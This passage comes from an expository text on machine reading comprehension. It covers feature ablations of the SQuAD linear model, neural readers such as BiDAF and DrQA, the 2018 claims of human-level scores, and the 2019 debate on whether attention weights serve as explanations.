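In one example from the paper, with a syntactic distance of 6, the question is what impact the high school education movement had on the presence of skilled workers, and the passage says that during the movement "there was an increase in skilled workers". The model's F1 fell as syntactic distance grew, while people did about equally well throughout. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest using the size of such a fall to judge whether a model generalises in the right way. But syntactic distance is a limited measure of difficulty. Models trained on SQuAD did much worse on questions that Miller and colleagues collected about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, and differences in syntactic distance explained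 only a small part of the drop.

### Memorised word pairs

The model's F1 was 91.7 on its training questions and 51.0 on the development questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed feature groups and trained again:

| Removed | Training F1 | Development F1 | Loss on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 | 51.0 | – |
| Word pairs and grammatical paths | 33.9 | 35.8 | 15.2 |
| Word pairs | 53.5 | 45.4 | 5.6 |
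| Grammatical paths | 91.4 | 46.4 | 4.6 |
| Shared words | 91.7 | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Parts of speech | 91.7 | 49.7 | 1.3 |
| Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 91.7 | 50.3 | 0.7 |
| Type of constituent | 91.7 | 50.4 | 0.6 |
| Lengths | 91.8 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Rarity of the answer's words | 91.7 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Grammatical root | 91.7 | 50.6 | 0.4 |

Removing word pairs lowers training F1 by 38.2 points but development F1 by only 5.6, so most of what these features add in training is memorised. The true gap between training and development is probably wider than the 40.7 points in the first row, because development answers are scored against the closest of several reference answers, while training questions have only one. This may also be why the model without word pairs and paths scores higher on development questions than on training questions.

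The linear model can memorise so much partly because it has about 2,000 features for every training question. In the sentence about gravity, the four words within two grammatical links of the answer are "under", "falls", "that" and "vapor". Combining each of them, and the answer, with the five words of the question gives 25 word pairs. Pairs such as "what" and "that" are common, but "precipitation" and "vapor" may occur together in only one training paragraph.

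Rajpurkar and colleagues trained with AdaGrad, a method that takes larger steps for weights that have changed little so far. To get each step, it divides the weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's squared gradients so far, including the current one, and multiplies by a fixed rate, here 0.1. The first step is therefore 0.1, however small the gradient. If the gradient stays the same, the next two steps are about 0.07 (0.1/√2) and 0.06 (0.1/√3). Training goes through each question three times, so a word pair that occurs with only one question can reach a weight of about 0.23.

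Ten such pairs add 2.3 to the score of the right answer, which multiplies its odds against another candidate by e^2.3, or about 10. If ten rare pairs also lower the wrong candidate's score by 2.3, the factor is about 100. This calculation is rough because gradients usually shrink as a model improves, and a penalty on large weights also keeps the weights slightly smaller. But it shows that many small weights can together store the answer to one question. Most of those pairs do not occur for a new question.

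Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the development score. Some of the word pairs are evidently useful, since removing all of them lowers the score by 5.6 points, and a uniform penalty weakens the useful pairs along with the accidental ones.

Grammatical paths, by contrast, hardly affect the training score but add 4.6 points on development questions. The CNN ranker's only feature that needed a full parse added 1.5 points. Grammar probably matters more here because the SQuAD model has to choose among the phrases of a sentence, while all the possible answers were already marked in the CNN data.

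### What a person can read in the weights

The model is fairly easy to read for a single answer. Lipton distinguishes a model's total size from the amount of calculation needed for one prediction. A decision tree can have a huge number of branches, but each prediction follows only one path through them. Similarly, the score for "gravity" uses only 25 word pairs, some dependency paths and perhaps a few dozen other features. A person could list their weights, cancel those that "meteorology" shares, and see where the difference between the two scores comes from. This explanation is strictly faithful because the model computes nothing else.

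But reading all 180 million weights in the model, at one per second, would take almost six years without a break. Starting with the largest weights wouldn't solve the problem, because many small ones can decide an answer together, as the ten rare pairs do.

Correlated features also make individual weights misleading. Suppose the word pairs "fall" with "gravity" and "precipitation" with "gravity" occur in the same training question and nowhere else, and their weights must add up to 1.0. The penalty during training is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1² + 0² = 1 if one pair gets the full 1.0, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if each pair gets 0.5, so training favours the even split. With ten such pairs, each would get 0.1 and look unimportant. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) lists little correlation between features as one of the conditions for interpreting a linear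 model's coefficients, and SQuAD's word pairs clearly don't meet it.

The ablation is misleading in a similar way. The losses from removing the word-pair and path features separately add up to 10.2 points, but removing both together lowers the score by 15.2.

A smaller model would be easier to read. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) mentions sparsity, or forcing most weights to zero, as a way to make linear models more interpretable. Rajpurkar and colleagues didn't publish a sparse version, but their ablation gives some idea of how much performance a smaller model would lose. By their definitions, the model without word pairs and paths has 133 features for shared words, lengths, rarity and roots, plus others for constituent types and parts of speech. A patient person could read most of these weights, but the model's F1 on the development set is only 35.8.

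Even a weight that many examples support may describe the dataset more than the language. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) warns that interpreting weights assumes the process that generates the data is stable. High weights for words shared by the question and passage partly reflect how SQuAD was made, with workers writing questions while they could see the passage. Questions from people who have not seen the passage would probably share fewer words with it. Relying on shared words is risky even on SQuAD, since the model did worse when researchers later added distracting sentences to the passages.

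Because the features have names, anyone who doubts the weight for "cause" with "under" can still search the training set for questions in which that pair occurs. If there is only one, the weight is probably an accident, but if there are hundreds, most with the right answer beside "under", it is more likely to reflect a real pattern. A single LSTM parameter has no such list of examples to check, because it is used for every word of every passage.

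## SQuAD from 2016 to 2018: Match-LSTM, BiDAF and the DrQA reader

The linear model usually found the right sentence but often returned the wrong words from it. Within a year of SQuAD's release, neural readers had raised F1 on the test set from 51.0 to 79.0. They predicted where in the passage the answer begins and ends, rather than choosing from a list of phrases supplied by a parser. They learned most of what they needed from examples, though the DrQA reader, which was more accurate than Match-LSTM and BiDAF, also used several hand-designed features.

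### Predicting a start and an end

A SQuAD passage of average length has 134 words and contains about 9,000 spans. A network gives each word one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last, so it needs only 268 probabilities and doesn't have to score each span separately. A span's score is the start probability of its first word times the end probability of its last word, and the network returns the span with the highest score. It can therefore return answers that are not grammatical units, which the linear model could not do.

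Suppose the passage is "Broncos beat Carolina Panthers", the question is which team won, and a network produces these invented probabilities:

| Word | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Broncos | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| beat | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carolina | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Panthers | 0.08 | 0.53 |

A four-word sentence has ten possible answer spans, each scored by multiplying its start and end probabilities. "Broncos" scores 0.50 × 0.42 = 0.21, and "Carolina Panthers" scores 0.40 × 0.53 = 0.21. The whole sentence scores higher, at 0.50 × 0.53 = 0.27, so the network returns all four words. The probabilities are split between the two teams, and the highest product combines the start of one name with the end of the other.

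A network can avoid this by computing separate end probabilities for each possible start. Suppose an answer starting at "Broncos" ends there with probability 0.84 and at "Panthers" with probability 0.12, and an answer starting at "Carolina" ends at "Panthers" with probability 0.95. "Broncos" then scores 0.42, "Carolina Panthers" 0.38 and the whole sentence 0.06. These figures are consistent with the end probabilities in the table, which are averages over all the starts.

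Training lowers a loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities at the correct start and end. Here it is −ln 0.50 − ln 0.42 = 0.69 + 0.87 = 1.56. The loss gives no credit for partial overlap with the correct answer. In an example from Chen, the correct answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017", but "Warriors" counts as no better than the unrelated word "history". Adding word overlap to the training objective raised the F1 of one later reader from 82.1 to 83.1.

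### Match-LSTM with an answer pointer

Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, adapted a network they had built to decide whether one text implies another. It works in four steps:

1. An LSTM reads the passage and the question separately, producing a vector hᵢ for each passage word and a vector qⱼ for each question word.
2. At each passage word, the network computes attention weights over the question words. It then joins the weighted average of the question vectors to hᵢ.
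3. Another LSTM, the match-LSTM, reads these joined vectors from left to right, and a second one reads them from right to left.
4. The answer pointer computes attention over the passage and uses the weights directly as start probabilities. It then does the same for the end.

For the left-to-right direction, steps 2 and 3 are

αᵢⱼ = softmax over all j of w · tanh(W₁qⱼ + W₂hᵢ + W₃rᵢ₋₁ + b)

zᵢ = [hᵢ ; Σⱼ αᵢⱼ qⱼ]

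rᵢ = LSTM(zᵢ, rᵢ₋₁)

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The attention weights depend on rᵢ₋₁, the match-LSTM's output at the previous word, so earlier matches affect later weights. The pointer computes the end probabilities from an average over all likely starts rather than from one particular start, so it only partly avoids the problem in the four-word example.

Wang and Jiang also tried a version that picks the answer's words one at a time until it predicts the end of the answer, but those words need not be adjacent. Its F1 on the development set was 68.2, against 71.2 for the version that predicts only the answer's first and last words. Limiting answers to 15 words raised the latter's F1 to 72.7. Their best single network had an F1 of 73.7 and an exact match of 64.7% on the test set.

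That network has 1.4 million parameters besides its fixed word vectors, less than 1% of the linear model's 180 million weights. It is still harder to interpret, because its parameters don't correspond to named features.

The attention weights offer some help in explaining the network's answers. In a passage about Nikola Tesla's schooling, the match-LSTM connects "German", the right answer, with the word "language" in the question. Another question asks why Tesla went to Karlovac. The network returned "to attend school at the Higher Real Gymnasium", which differs from the reference answer only by the word "to", but the weights are spread too evenly to show how it found this answer.

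### BiDAF: attention in both directions

The attention networks for CNN/Daily Mail reduced the whole article to one weighted average before choosing an answer. BiDAF, short for Bi-Directional Attention Flow, keeps a vector for every passage word until the end, so that it loses less information on the way. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, describe six layers:

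1. **Characters.** A convolutional network turns the letters of each word into a vector, which helps with rare words.
2. **Words.** The reader adds a ready-made GloVe vector for each word.
3. **Context.** LSTMs in both directions read the passage and the question, producing vectors hₜ and uⱼ.
4. **Attention.** The reader compares every passage word with every question word.
5. **Modelling.** Two more layers of LSTMs read the passage again, now with information about the question at each word.
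6. **Output.** The reader computes start probabilities, passes the vectors through one more LSTM layer and computes end probabilities.

The similarity of passage word t and question word j is

sₜⱼ = w · [hₜ ; uⱼ ; hₜ∘uⱼ]

where w is a learned vector and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The table uses invented similarities for three passage words and two question words.

| Passage word | Similarity to "causes" | Similarity to "fall" | Weights on "causes" and "fall" | Higher similarity | Weight of the passage word |
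|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0 | 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 3 | 0.67 |
| under | 1 | 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 | 0.09 |
| gravity | 2 | 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 2 | 0.24 |

For attention from the passage to the question, BiDAF applies softmax to each row of similarities, so every passage word gets its own weighted average of the question vectors, ũₜ. For the opposite direction, it takes the higher similarity in each row and applies softmax to that column. The resulting weights give a single average of the passage vectors, h̃, which BiDAF copies to every position. The modelling layer then receives

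gₜ = [hₜ ; ũₜ ; hₜ∘ũₜ ; hₜ∘h̃]

BiDAF scored an F1 of 77.3 and an exact match of 68.0% on the test set. An ensemble of twelve networks raised F1 to 81.1 and exact match to 73.3%. The full single reader also had an F1 of 77.3 on the development set. Removing attention from the passage to the question lowered that score to 67.7, while removing attention from the question to the passage lowered it only to 73.7, and removing the character vectors only to 75.4.

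Seo and colleagues also tried leaving the product hₜ∘uⱼ out of the similarity, which lowered F1 by 7.6 points to 69.7. Without the product, the similarity is a sum a · hₜ + b · uⱼ, where a and b are the remaining parts of w. When softmax normalizes over the question words for one passage word, the factor exp(a · hₜ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. All passage words then put the same weights on the question words. This attention no longer matches passage words to question words, which is why F1 falls close to the 67.7 of the reader without it.

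BiDAF seems to have learned something like a feature for the type of answer a question needs, though nobody built one in. Seo and colleagues looked up the passage words whose vectors were closest to that of "when". These were words such as "after", "he" and "but" in the pretrained vectors, and years such as 1945 and 1991 after the context layer. For "where", the nearest words after that layer included "Rotterdam" and "location".

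BiDAF also correctly answered more than 86% of the questions that the linear model got right. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses much of the information in the hand-designed features. The overlap is weak evidence for that, because both systems can answer easy questions correctly even if they use different information.

In a sample of 50 BiDAF mistakes, half were answers that started or ended in the wrong place, such as "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7". Another 28% involved grammar. For example, one passage mentions a piece of paper "on which Luther had written his last statement". When asked what was later discovered written by Luther, BiDAF returned "A piece of paper" instead of "his last statement".

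### The DrQA reader and its hand-made inputs

DrQA is a system that answers questions from the whole of English Wikipedia, by searching for five articles and passing them to a reader. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, also tested the reader on SQuAD's own passages. It developed from the Stanford reader for CNN/Daily Mail and has a simpler attention design than BiDAF, but it receives more information about each passage word:

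- **A word vector** of 300 numbers.
- **Word match**, three yes-or-no features for whether the word occurs in the question exactly as written, ignoring capitals, or in its dictionary form.
- **Word properties**, namely its part of speech, its frequency in the passage and whether it names a person, place or other entity.
- **Soft alignment**, a weighted average of the question's word vectors that favours words similar to the passage word. For "vehicle" in the passage, "car" in the question would get a high weight.

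If E(x) is the vector of word x and g is a small one-layer network, the soft alignment for passage word i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ E(qⱼ), where aᵢⱼ = softmax over all j of g(E(pᵢ)) · g(E(qⱼ))

Three layers of LSTMs in both directions read all these inputs and produce a vector pᵢ for each passage word. Further LSTMs read the question, and a weighted average turns their output into one vector q. The probabilities are then

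P_start(i) = softmax over all i of pᵢᵀ W_s q

P_end(i) = softmax over all i of pᵢᵀ W_e q

The DrQA reader predicts the start and end of the answer independently, so it could join the start of one candidate to the end of another, as in the four-word example. It still scored higher on the test set than the more elaborate designs. The table gives results for single networks and includes FastQA, another simple reader from the same months.

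| Reader | Hand-designed features | Exact match (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | All | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| Match-LSTM | None | 64.7 | 73.7 |
| BiDAF | None | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| FastQA | Word match | 68.4 | 77.1 |
| DrQA reader | Word match, word properties | 70.0 | 79.0 |

These readers were trained end-to-end to different degrees. Training on SQuAD adjusts the DrQA reader's LSTMs, attention and output together, but separate language tools supply the parts of speech, entity types and dictionary forms. Training on SQuAD cannot correct a tool that labels a word wrongly. Match-LSTM and BiDAF come closer to being fully end-to-end, although both start from word vectors pretrained on other text.

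Chen and colleagues measured how much the extra inputs contributed on the development set.

| Removed | F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8 | – |
| Word properties | 78.0 | 0.8 |
| Word match | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| Soft alignment | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| Word match and soft alignment | 59.4 | 19.4 |

The DrQA reader depends heavily on having at least one of two inputs, word match or soft alignment. Adding either to a reader with neither raises F1 by 17.9 points, and then adding the other raises it by only 1.5 more. Removing one input at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant.

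The design explains much of this overlap. If a passage word also occurs in the question, its soft alignment is likely to be close to its own vector, so the LSTMs can detect a match by comparing the two. If both inputs are removed, the LSTMs process the passage without any information about the question, which is used only in the final formula.

The word properties helped little on SQuAD, and Chen and colleagues dropped them and the dictionary forms when DrQA searched all of Wikipedia, because they didn't improve results there. Exact match on the development questions fell from 69.5% when DrQA was given the right paragraph to 49.4% when it was given the right article and 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the errors within the right article to sentences that are closely related to the question but don't answer it. Some questions also become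 ambiguous without the paragraph they were written for.

### FastQA and a simple heuristic

Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, asked how much of this machinery SQuAD required. They started from the heuristic of choosing a span that has the right type for the question and is near many of the question's words. One question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. One sentence in the passage describes building activity in palaces and churches, and the next lists examples, ending with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A person would connect the two sentences to be sure, but looking for a date beside the church's name is enough to find the answer.

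FastQA, their main network, has a single layer of LSTMs in both directions and no layer that compares the passage and the question word by word. Its input includes two extra numbers for each passage word. The first is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The second measures the word's similarity to the question's words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the passage, much as the MCTest sliding window did. FastQA also computes end probabilities separately for each likely start, as in the second calculation for the Broncos.

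Without either number, the LSTMs had a development F1 of 58.2. Adding only the yes-or-no input, a hand-designed feature, raised it by 13.6 points to 71.8. Using both inputs gave 74.9, and adding character vectors gave 76.3. Weissenborn and colleagues suggest that LSTMs with information about the question can keep only what is relevant, instead of storing whatever any question might require. This would also explain why the DrQA reader did so badly without word match and soft alignment.

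Adding a comparison layer raised test-set F1 from 77.1 to 78.9 but roughly halved the network's speed. Weissenborn and colleagues found no particular type of question on which the larger network did better.

They then checked some of FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 wrong ones. For example, one question asks which religion the Yuan government discouraged to support Buddhism. FastQA took its answer from the phrase "Tibetan Buddhism", which has the right type and is close to the right words, but the correct answer is "Taoism". Weissenborn and colleagues conclude that FastQA mostly learns this heuristic, and that other readers probably do too.

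The wrong answers are better evidence for this than the correct ones, since a correct answer normally has the right type and appears near words from the question, no matter how the reader found it. A simpler network that they built to follow the heuristic directly, without LSTMs, had an F1 of only 56.2. The LSTMs must therefore add something important, even if they only help the network identify which words form a phrase and what type of answer it is.

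### What averages leave out about one answer

Suppose the DrQA reader correctly answers "gravity" when asked what causes precipitation to fall. Word match could connect the question to the passage, because "precipitation" occurs in both and "falls" has the same dictionary form as "fall". Soft alignment could connect both pairs as well. The ablation shows that the reader needs at least one of these features to do well on average, but not which one produced this answer. If a reader trained without word match still answered "gravity", we still wouldn't know which feature the original reader used, because training without word match could have made the new reader rely more on soft alignment.

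An average can also hide many changes in opposite directions. On the development set, Weissenborn and colleagues found 589 questions that only the larger version of FastQA answered correctly and 415 that only FastQA did. The larger version's net gain was 174 questions, or 1.6% of the set, but the result changed for 1,004 questions, or 9.5%. Many more answers may likewise have changed in the DrQA ablation than its 1.5-point loss suggests.

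Chen reports a mistake by the DrQA reader that shows how little can be learned from a wrong answer alone. The question asks for the total number of professors, instructors and lecturers at Harvard. The passage reads "Harvard's 2,400 professors, lecturers, and instructors instruct 7,200 undergraduates", and the reader answered 7,200. Both numbers have the right type and are close to the question's words. The correct answer, 2,400, is on average 2 words from "Harvard's", "professors", "lecturers" and "instructors", while 7,200 is on average 4.5 words from them, so a rule based on average distance would have chosen correctly. A rule based on grammar would also have done so, since 2,400 modifies "professors" and 7,200 modifies "undergraduates". Chen suggests that parsing the sentence could help with such cases.

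The other question is which team won Super Bowl 50. In the passage, the Denver Broncos, champion of one conference, defeated the Carolina Panthers, champion of the other, "to earn their third Super Bowl title". The reader answered "Carolina Panthers". According to Chen, "champion" describes both teams, and the reader failed to infer from "X defeated Y" that X won. Distance favours the wrong answer here, since "Panthers" is 6 words before "Super Bowl" and "Broncos" is 15.

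A preference for nearby words could therefore explain the answer about the Super Bowl but not the one about Harvard. The linear model's weights would show which features led it to choose between 2,400 and 7,200, but the DrQA reader's start probabilities show only that one number scored higher. To find out why, a researcher has to change the input or trace the score back to individual words.

### R-NET, QANet and ELMo

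Later readers still predicted a start and an end but changed other parts. R-NET, from Microsoft, adds attention from each passage word to the rest of the passage, so the vector for "they" can include information from a name several sentences away. As a single network, it reached a test F1 of 79.7. QANet replaces the LSTMs with convolutions and attention, which are faster because they don't have to process the words in order. It reached a development F1 of 82.7, and translating passages into French and back to create more training examples added 1.1 points. ELMo changes the word vectors. Its LSTMs, pretrained on a large amount of text to predict the next or previous word, give each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Adding these vectors to an extended BiDAF raised test F1 from 81.1 to 85.8, the largest gain in Chen's overview, though Chen warns that gains measured on different readers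 are not directly comparable. BERT later relied much more on pretraining.

### The human-level scores of January 2018

In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba announced that their systems had reached or passed human performance on SQuAD. A headline on Microsoft's news page described an AI that can answer questions about a document "as well as a person". In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, the company's chief scientist for natural language processing, Luo Si, called the result a milestone at which "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that Alibaba's model had answered more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is for training. The test set has 9,533 questions, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

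| | Exact match (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per question | 82.304 | 7,846 |
| Alibaba's SLQA+, 11 January | 82.440 | 7,859 |
| Microsoft's R-NET, submitted 3 January | 82.650 | 7,879 |

Alibaba's system beat the human score by 13 questions and Microsoft's beat it by 33. As with ProRead's lead on ProcessBank, whether these leads are significant depends on how many questions only one side got right. At the usual 5% level, a lead of 13 is significant only if there were no more than about 44 such questions, and a lead of 33 only if there were no more than about 280. The worker answers and the systems each missed more than 1,600 questions and are unlikely to have missed nearly the same ones. The results are therefore better evidence that the systems did "as well as a person" on this measure than that they "surpass" people. Alibaba's score also came from combining several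 networks, and its best single network had an exact match of 79.2%, below the human score.

The choice of measure mattered even more. According to Alibaba Cloud, Rajpurkar, who ran the SQuAD competition, welcomed SLQA+ as the first model to beat people on exact match but added that people still led by 2.5 points on F1. No system passed the human F1 score until September 2018.

Exact match gives a trained system an advantage over a worker here, because workers disagree mostly about where answers begin and end. A network can learn from more than 87,000 training examples whether workers tend to include a word such as "articles" before "1 to 7", while a worker who answers a few questions has no such practice. Passing 82.3% therefore shows that a system was as good as one worker at predicting which words other workers would mark, which is a narrower skill than reading as well as a person.

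Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia was more cautious than the headline writers and told City AM that the milestone was "just a start". In a later post, Microsoft still credited R-NET as the first system to match people on SQuAD, but added that such readers do less well on documents from specialised fields.

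## Attention weights as explanations

An ablation shows what a reader needs on average. Attention weights seem more specific, because they give every word of the passage a number each time the reader answers a question. From 2015 on, researchers printed these numbers as heatmaps, with stronger shading behind higher-weighted words, and often presented them as explanations. In 2019, several groups tested whether this was justified. One test used the CNN questions and a network much like the Attentive Reader.

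### What the builders saw in their heatmaps

Hermann and colleagues interpreted each weight as how much the network attends to a word when answering, and wrote that attention let them visualise how the network reaches its answer. One heatmap is for the question "ent119 identifies deceased sailor as X, who leaves behind a wife". The article reports that someone "was killed in a parachute accident" and that "he was identified thursday as special warfare operator 3rd class ent23". The Attentive Reader correctly answered ent23. Hermann and colleagues concluded that to answer confidently, the network had to connect "killed" with "deceased" and "he" with the dead sailor. They also thought it combined such links with rough cues, such as how close the question's words are to a candidate.

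The heatmap cannot separate these two sources of evidence. A network that only matched "identifies" with "identified" and took the nearest name would also find ent23 and could put high weights on the same words. Hermann and colleagues did caution that the vector at each position also contains context from far away in the article, a point that later became central to the dispute.

Seo and colleagues plotted BiDAF's attention as a grid, with a row for each question word and a column for each passage word. In one grid, "where" matches locations. Names in the question usually match the same names in the passage, which they say helps the network locate possible answers. They conclude that BiDAF can answer complex questions "by attending to correct locations in the given paragraph". This is a causal claim, but the grids show only that high weights and correct answers occur together. BiDAF's later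 LSTM layers can also recombine the information before the network produces an answer.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

In the introductory example, "gravity" had an attention weight of 0.67, although a real reader's vector at that position also reflects "falls" and "under". Suppose each position's vector is a simple mixture of the three words, in these invented proportions:

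| Position | Attention weight | Share of "falls" | Share of "under" | Share of "gravity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| under | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| gravity | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The word "falls" then supplies 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.51 of the weighted average and "gravity" only 0.28, but a heatmap would still highlight "gravity". A real LSTM doesn't mix words in fixed proportions, so nobody can correct a heatmap with a table like this one. Researchers have to measure each word's influence in some other way and compare the results.

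### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made such a comparison. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain an answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Their main network uses a bidirectional LSTM and the same kind of attention formula as the Attentive Reader. It answered 64% of the CNN test questions correctly, about as many as the Attentive Reader. They also used several text classification tasks and bAbI, a set of short artificial stories in which one, two or three statements support each answer.

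For every question, they ranked the words of the passage by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. The gradient ranking uses the size of each word's gradient, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out ranking reflects how much the output changes when the word is missing. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

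It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages for the question-answering data:

| Questions | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, without LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

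If there are no ties, a τ of 0.20 means that 60% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was statistically significant for 99% of the CNN questions, but even a weak correlation is easy to detect in articles of about 760 words.

The last column shows results for a simpler network that processes each word separately, so each of its attention weights applies to a single word. Agreement is much closer there, which suggests that the way LSTMs mix information across words is a large part of the problem, as Jain and Wallace suspected. But the simpler network was markedly worse at answering questions, so replacing the LSTMs is not an easy remedy.

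Low values of τ may also exaggerate the disagreement. Most words in a news article have nothing to do with the question, and their order in any ranking is largely noise. Attention and gradients could agree on the five words that matter and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. But noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Across nearly all their datasets, those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, typically by more than 0.2.

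### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also asked whether a network would have given the same answer with different attention weights. To see how this can happen, suppose a passage has three positions with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

| | Weight on (2, 0) | Weight on (0, 2) | Weight on (1, 1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, 1) |
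| Second set | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The later layers receive only the average, so they return the same answer in both cases, even though one heatmap would highlight the first two words and the other would highlight only the third.

Long articles allow many such substitutions. With 128 LSTM cells in each direction, every position has a vector of 256 numbers. Keeping the weighted average of these vectors and the sum of the weights unchanged imposes 257 conditions on about 760 weights. That leaves around 500 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output, although the changes may have to be small because no weight can fall below zero.

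For each question, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but hardly altered the prediction. They measured the change in the prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If two candidates go from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.76 and 0.24, the distance is (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. They allowed a distance of up to 0.05 for question answering and 0.01 for classification. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets, as in the table above.

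"Attention is not Explanation" reports many cases, in all its datasets, in which quite different attention weights gave effectively the same output, even where the original network had put a high weight on one word. It plots the distributions but gives no percentage for the CNN news dataset.

One CNN question asks which federal education minister visited a store and saw cameras. The original weights highlight @entity13 in the sentence that describes the visit. The alternative weights highlight @entity13 in a later sentence, about the minister's accusation, and change the output by only 0.005. This fits the finding that the Stanford reader in effect adds up the attention on all mentions of a marker. Both sets of weights identify the answer, but the second highlights a sentence that doesn't support it, which is a reason to doubt the weights as a guide to evidence.

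Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights of each example 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small in the classification tasks, but Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that shuffling changed the predictions much more on CNN. This is consistent with the Attentive Reader's large loss of accuracy when every position had the same weight. The answer on CNN therefore depends on attention, but several different sets of weights can lead to the same answer.

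### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing. They objected to the search for alternative weights, for these reasons:

- **The weights belong to the network.** A trained component computes them, and it learned to do so together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each example and did not show that any trained network would produce the replacements.
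- **There can be more than one explanation.** Attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another set of weights with the same output doesn't refute the first.
- **There was no baseline.** Ordinary networks trained from different random starting values may also differ in their weights, and Jain and Wallace had not measured by how much.

In the minister example, the original weights describe a calculation the network performed, and the alternative weights describe one it could have performed with the same result. The alternative weights show that the answer did not require a high weight on the sentence about the visit, although many people would conclude from the heatmap that it did. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what the heatmap is for. It accurately records one step in the calculation, but it does not reliably identify the words without which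 the answer would have been different.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on classification tasks, leaving question answering to future work. They first trained networks with all attention weights fixed at the same value. F1 fell only from 90.2 to 87.9 on film reviews and from 96.4 to 96.0 on one set of news articles. Changing the weights can be expected to have little effect on a network that barely needs attention, so they dropped the two news datasets from the other tests. The CNN questions are a good test case by this criterion.

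Next they trained eight networks from different random starting values. The weights were similar across networks on short film-review sentences but varied a great deal on hospital records without a diabetes diagnosis. This variation makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for such records less surprising.

In the third test, they transferred the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. In the fourth, they trained a whole network to match the original network's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The last row of the table uses the weights from this fourth test.

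| Source of the weights | F1, diabetes records | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 40.4 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple network | 69.9 | 88.8 |
| Original LSTM network | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Network trained to differ | 50.3 | 70.0 |

The original weights helped most. The deliberately different ones usually did much worse, though the two were equal on a fourth dataset, of anemia records. Trained attention weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task. The test is weaker evidence about why the LSTM network made a particular prediction, because a different network made the test's predictions.

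The fourth test partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's result. On long film reviews, one such network had an F1 of 90.6, as good as the original, although the average divergence between their weights was 0.41 out of a possible 0.69. Whole networks can therefore make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. But larger differences in the weights came with larger changes in the predictions, a worse trade-off than the search on single examples had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful explanation.

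### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a test that doesn't depend on how many explanations an answer may have. They set some of a trained network's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the network's decision changed. This tests only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it receives, which is a lower standard than Jain and Wallace's because a network could pass even if those vectors no longer corresponded to single words.

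Removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the decision. In networks that assign weights to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. This is partly because a review or a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

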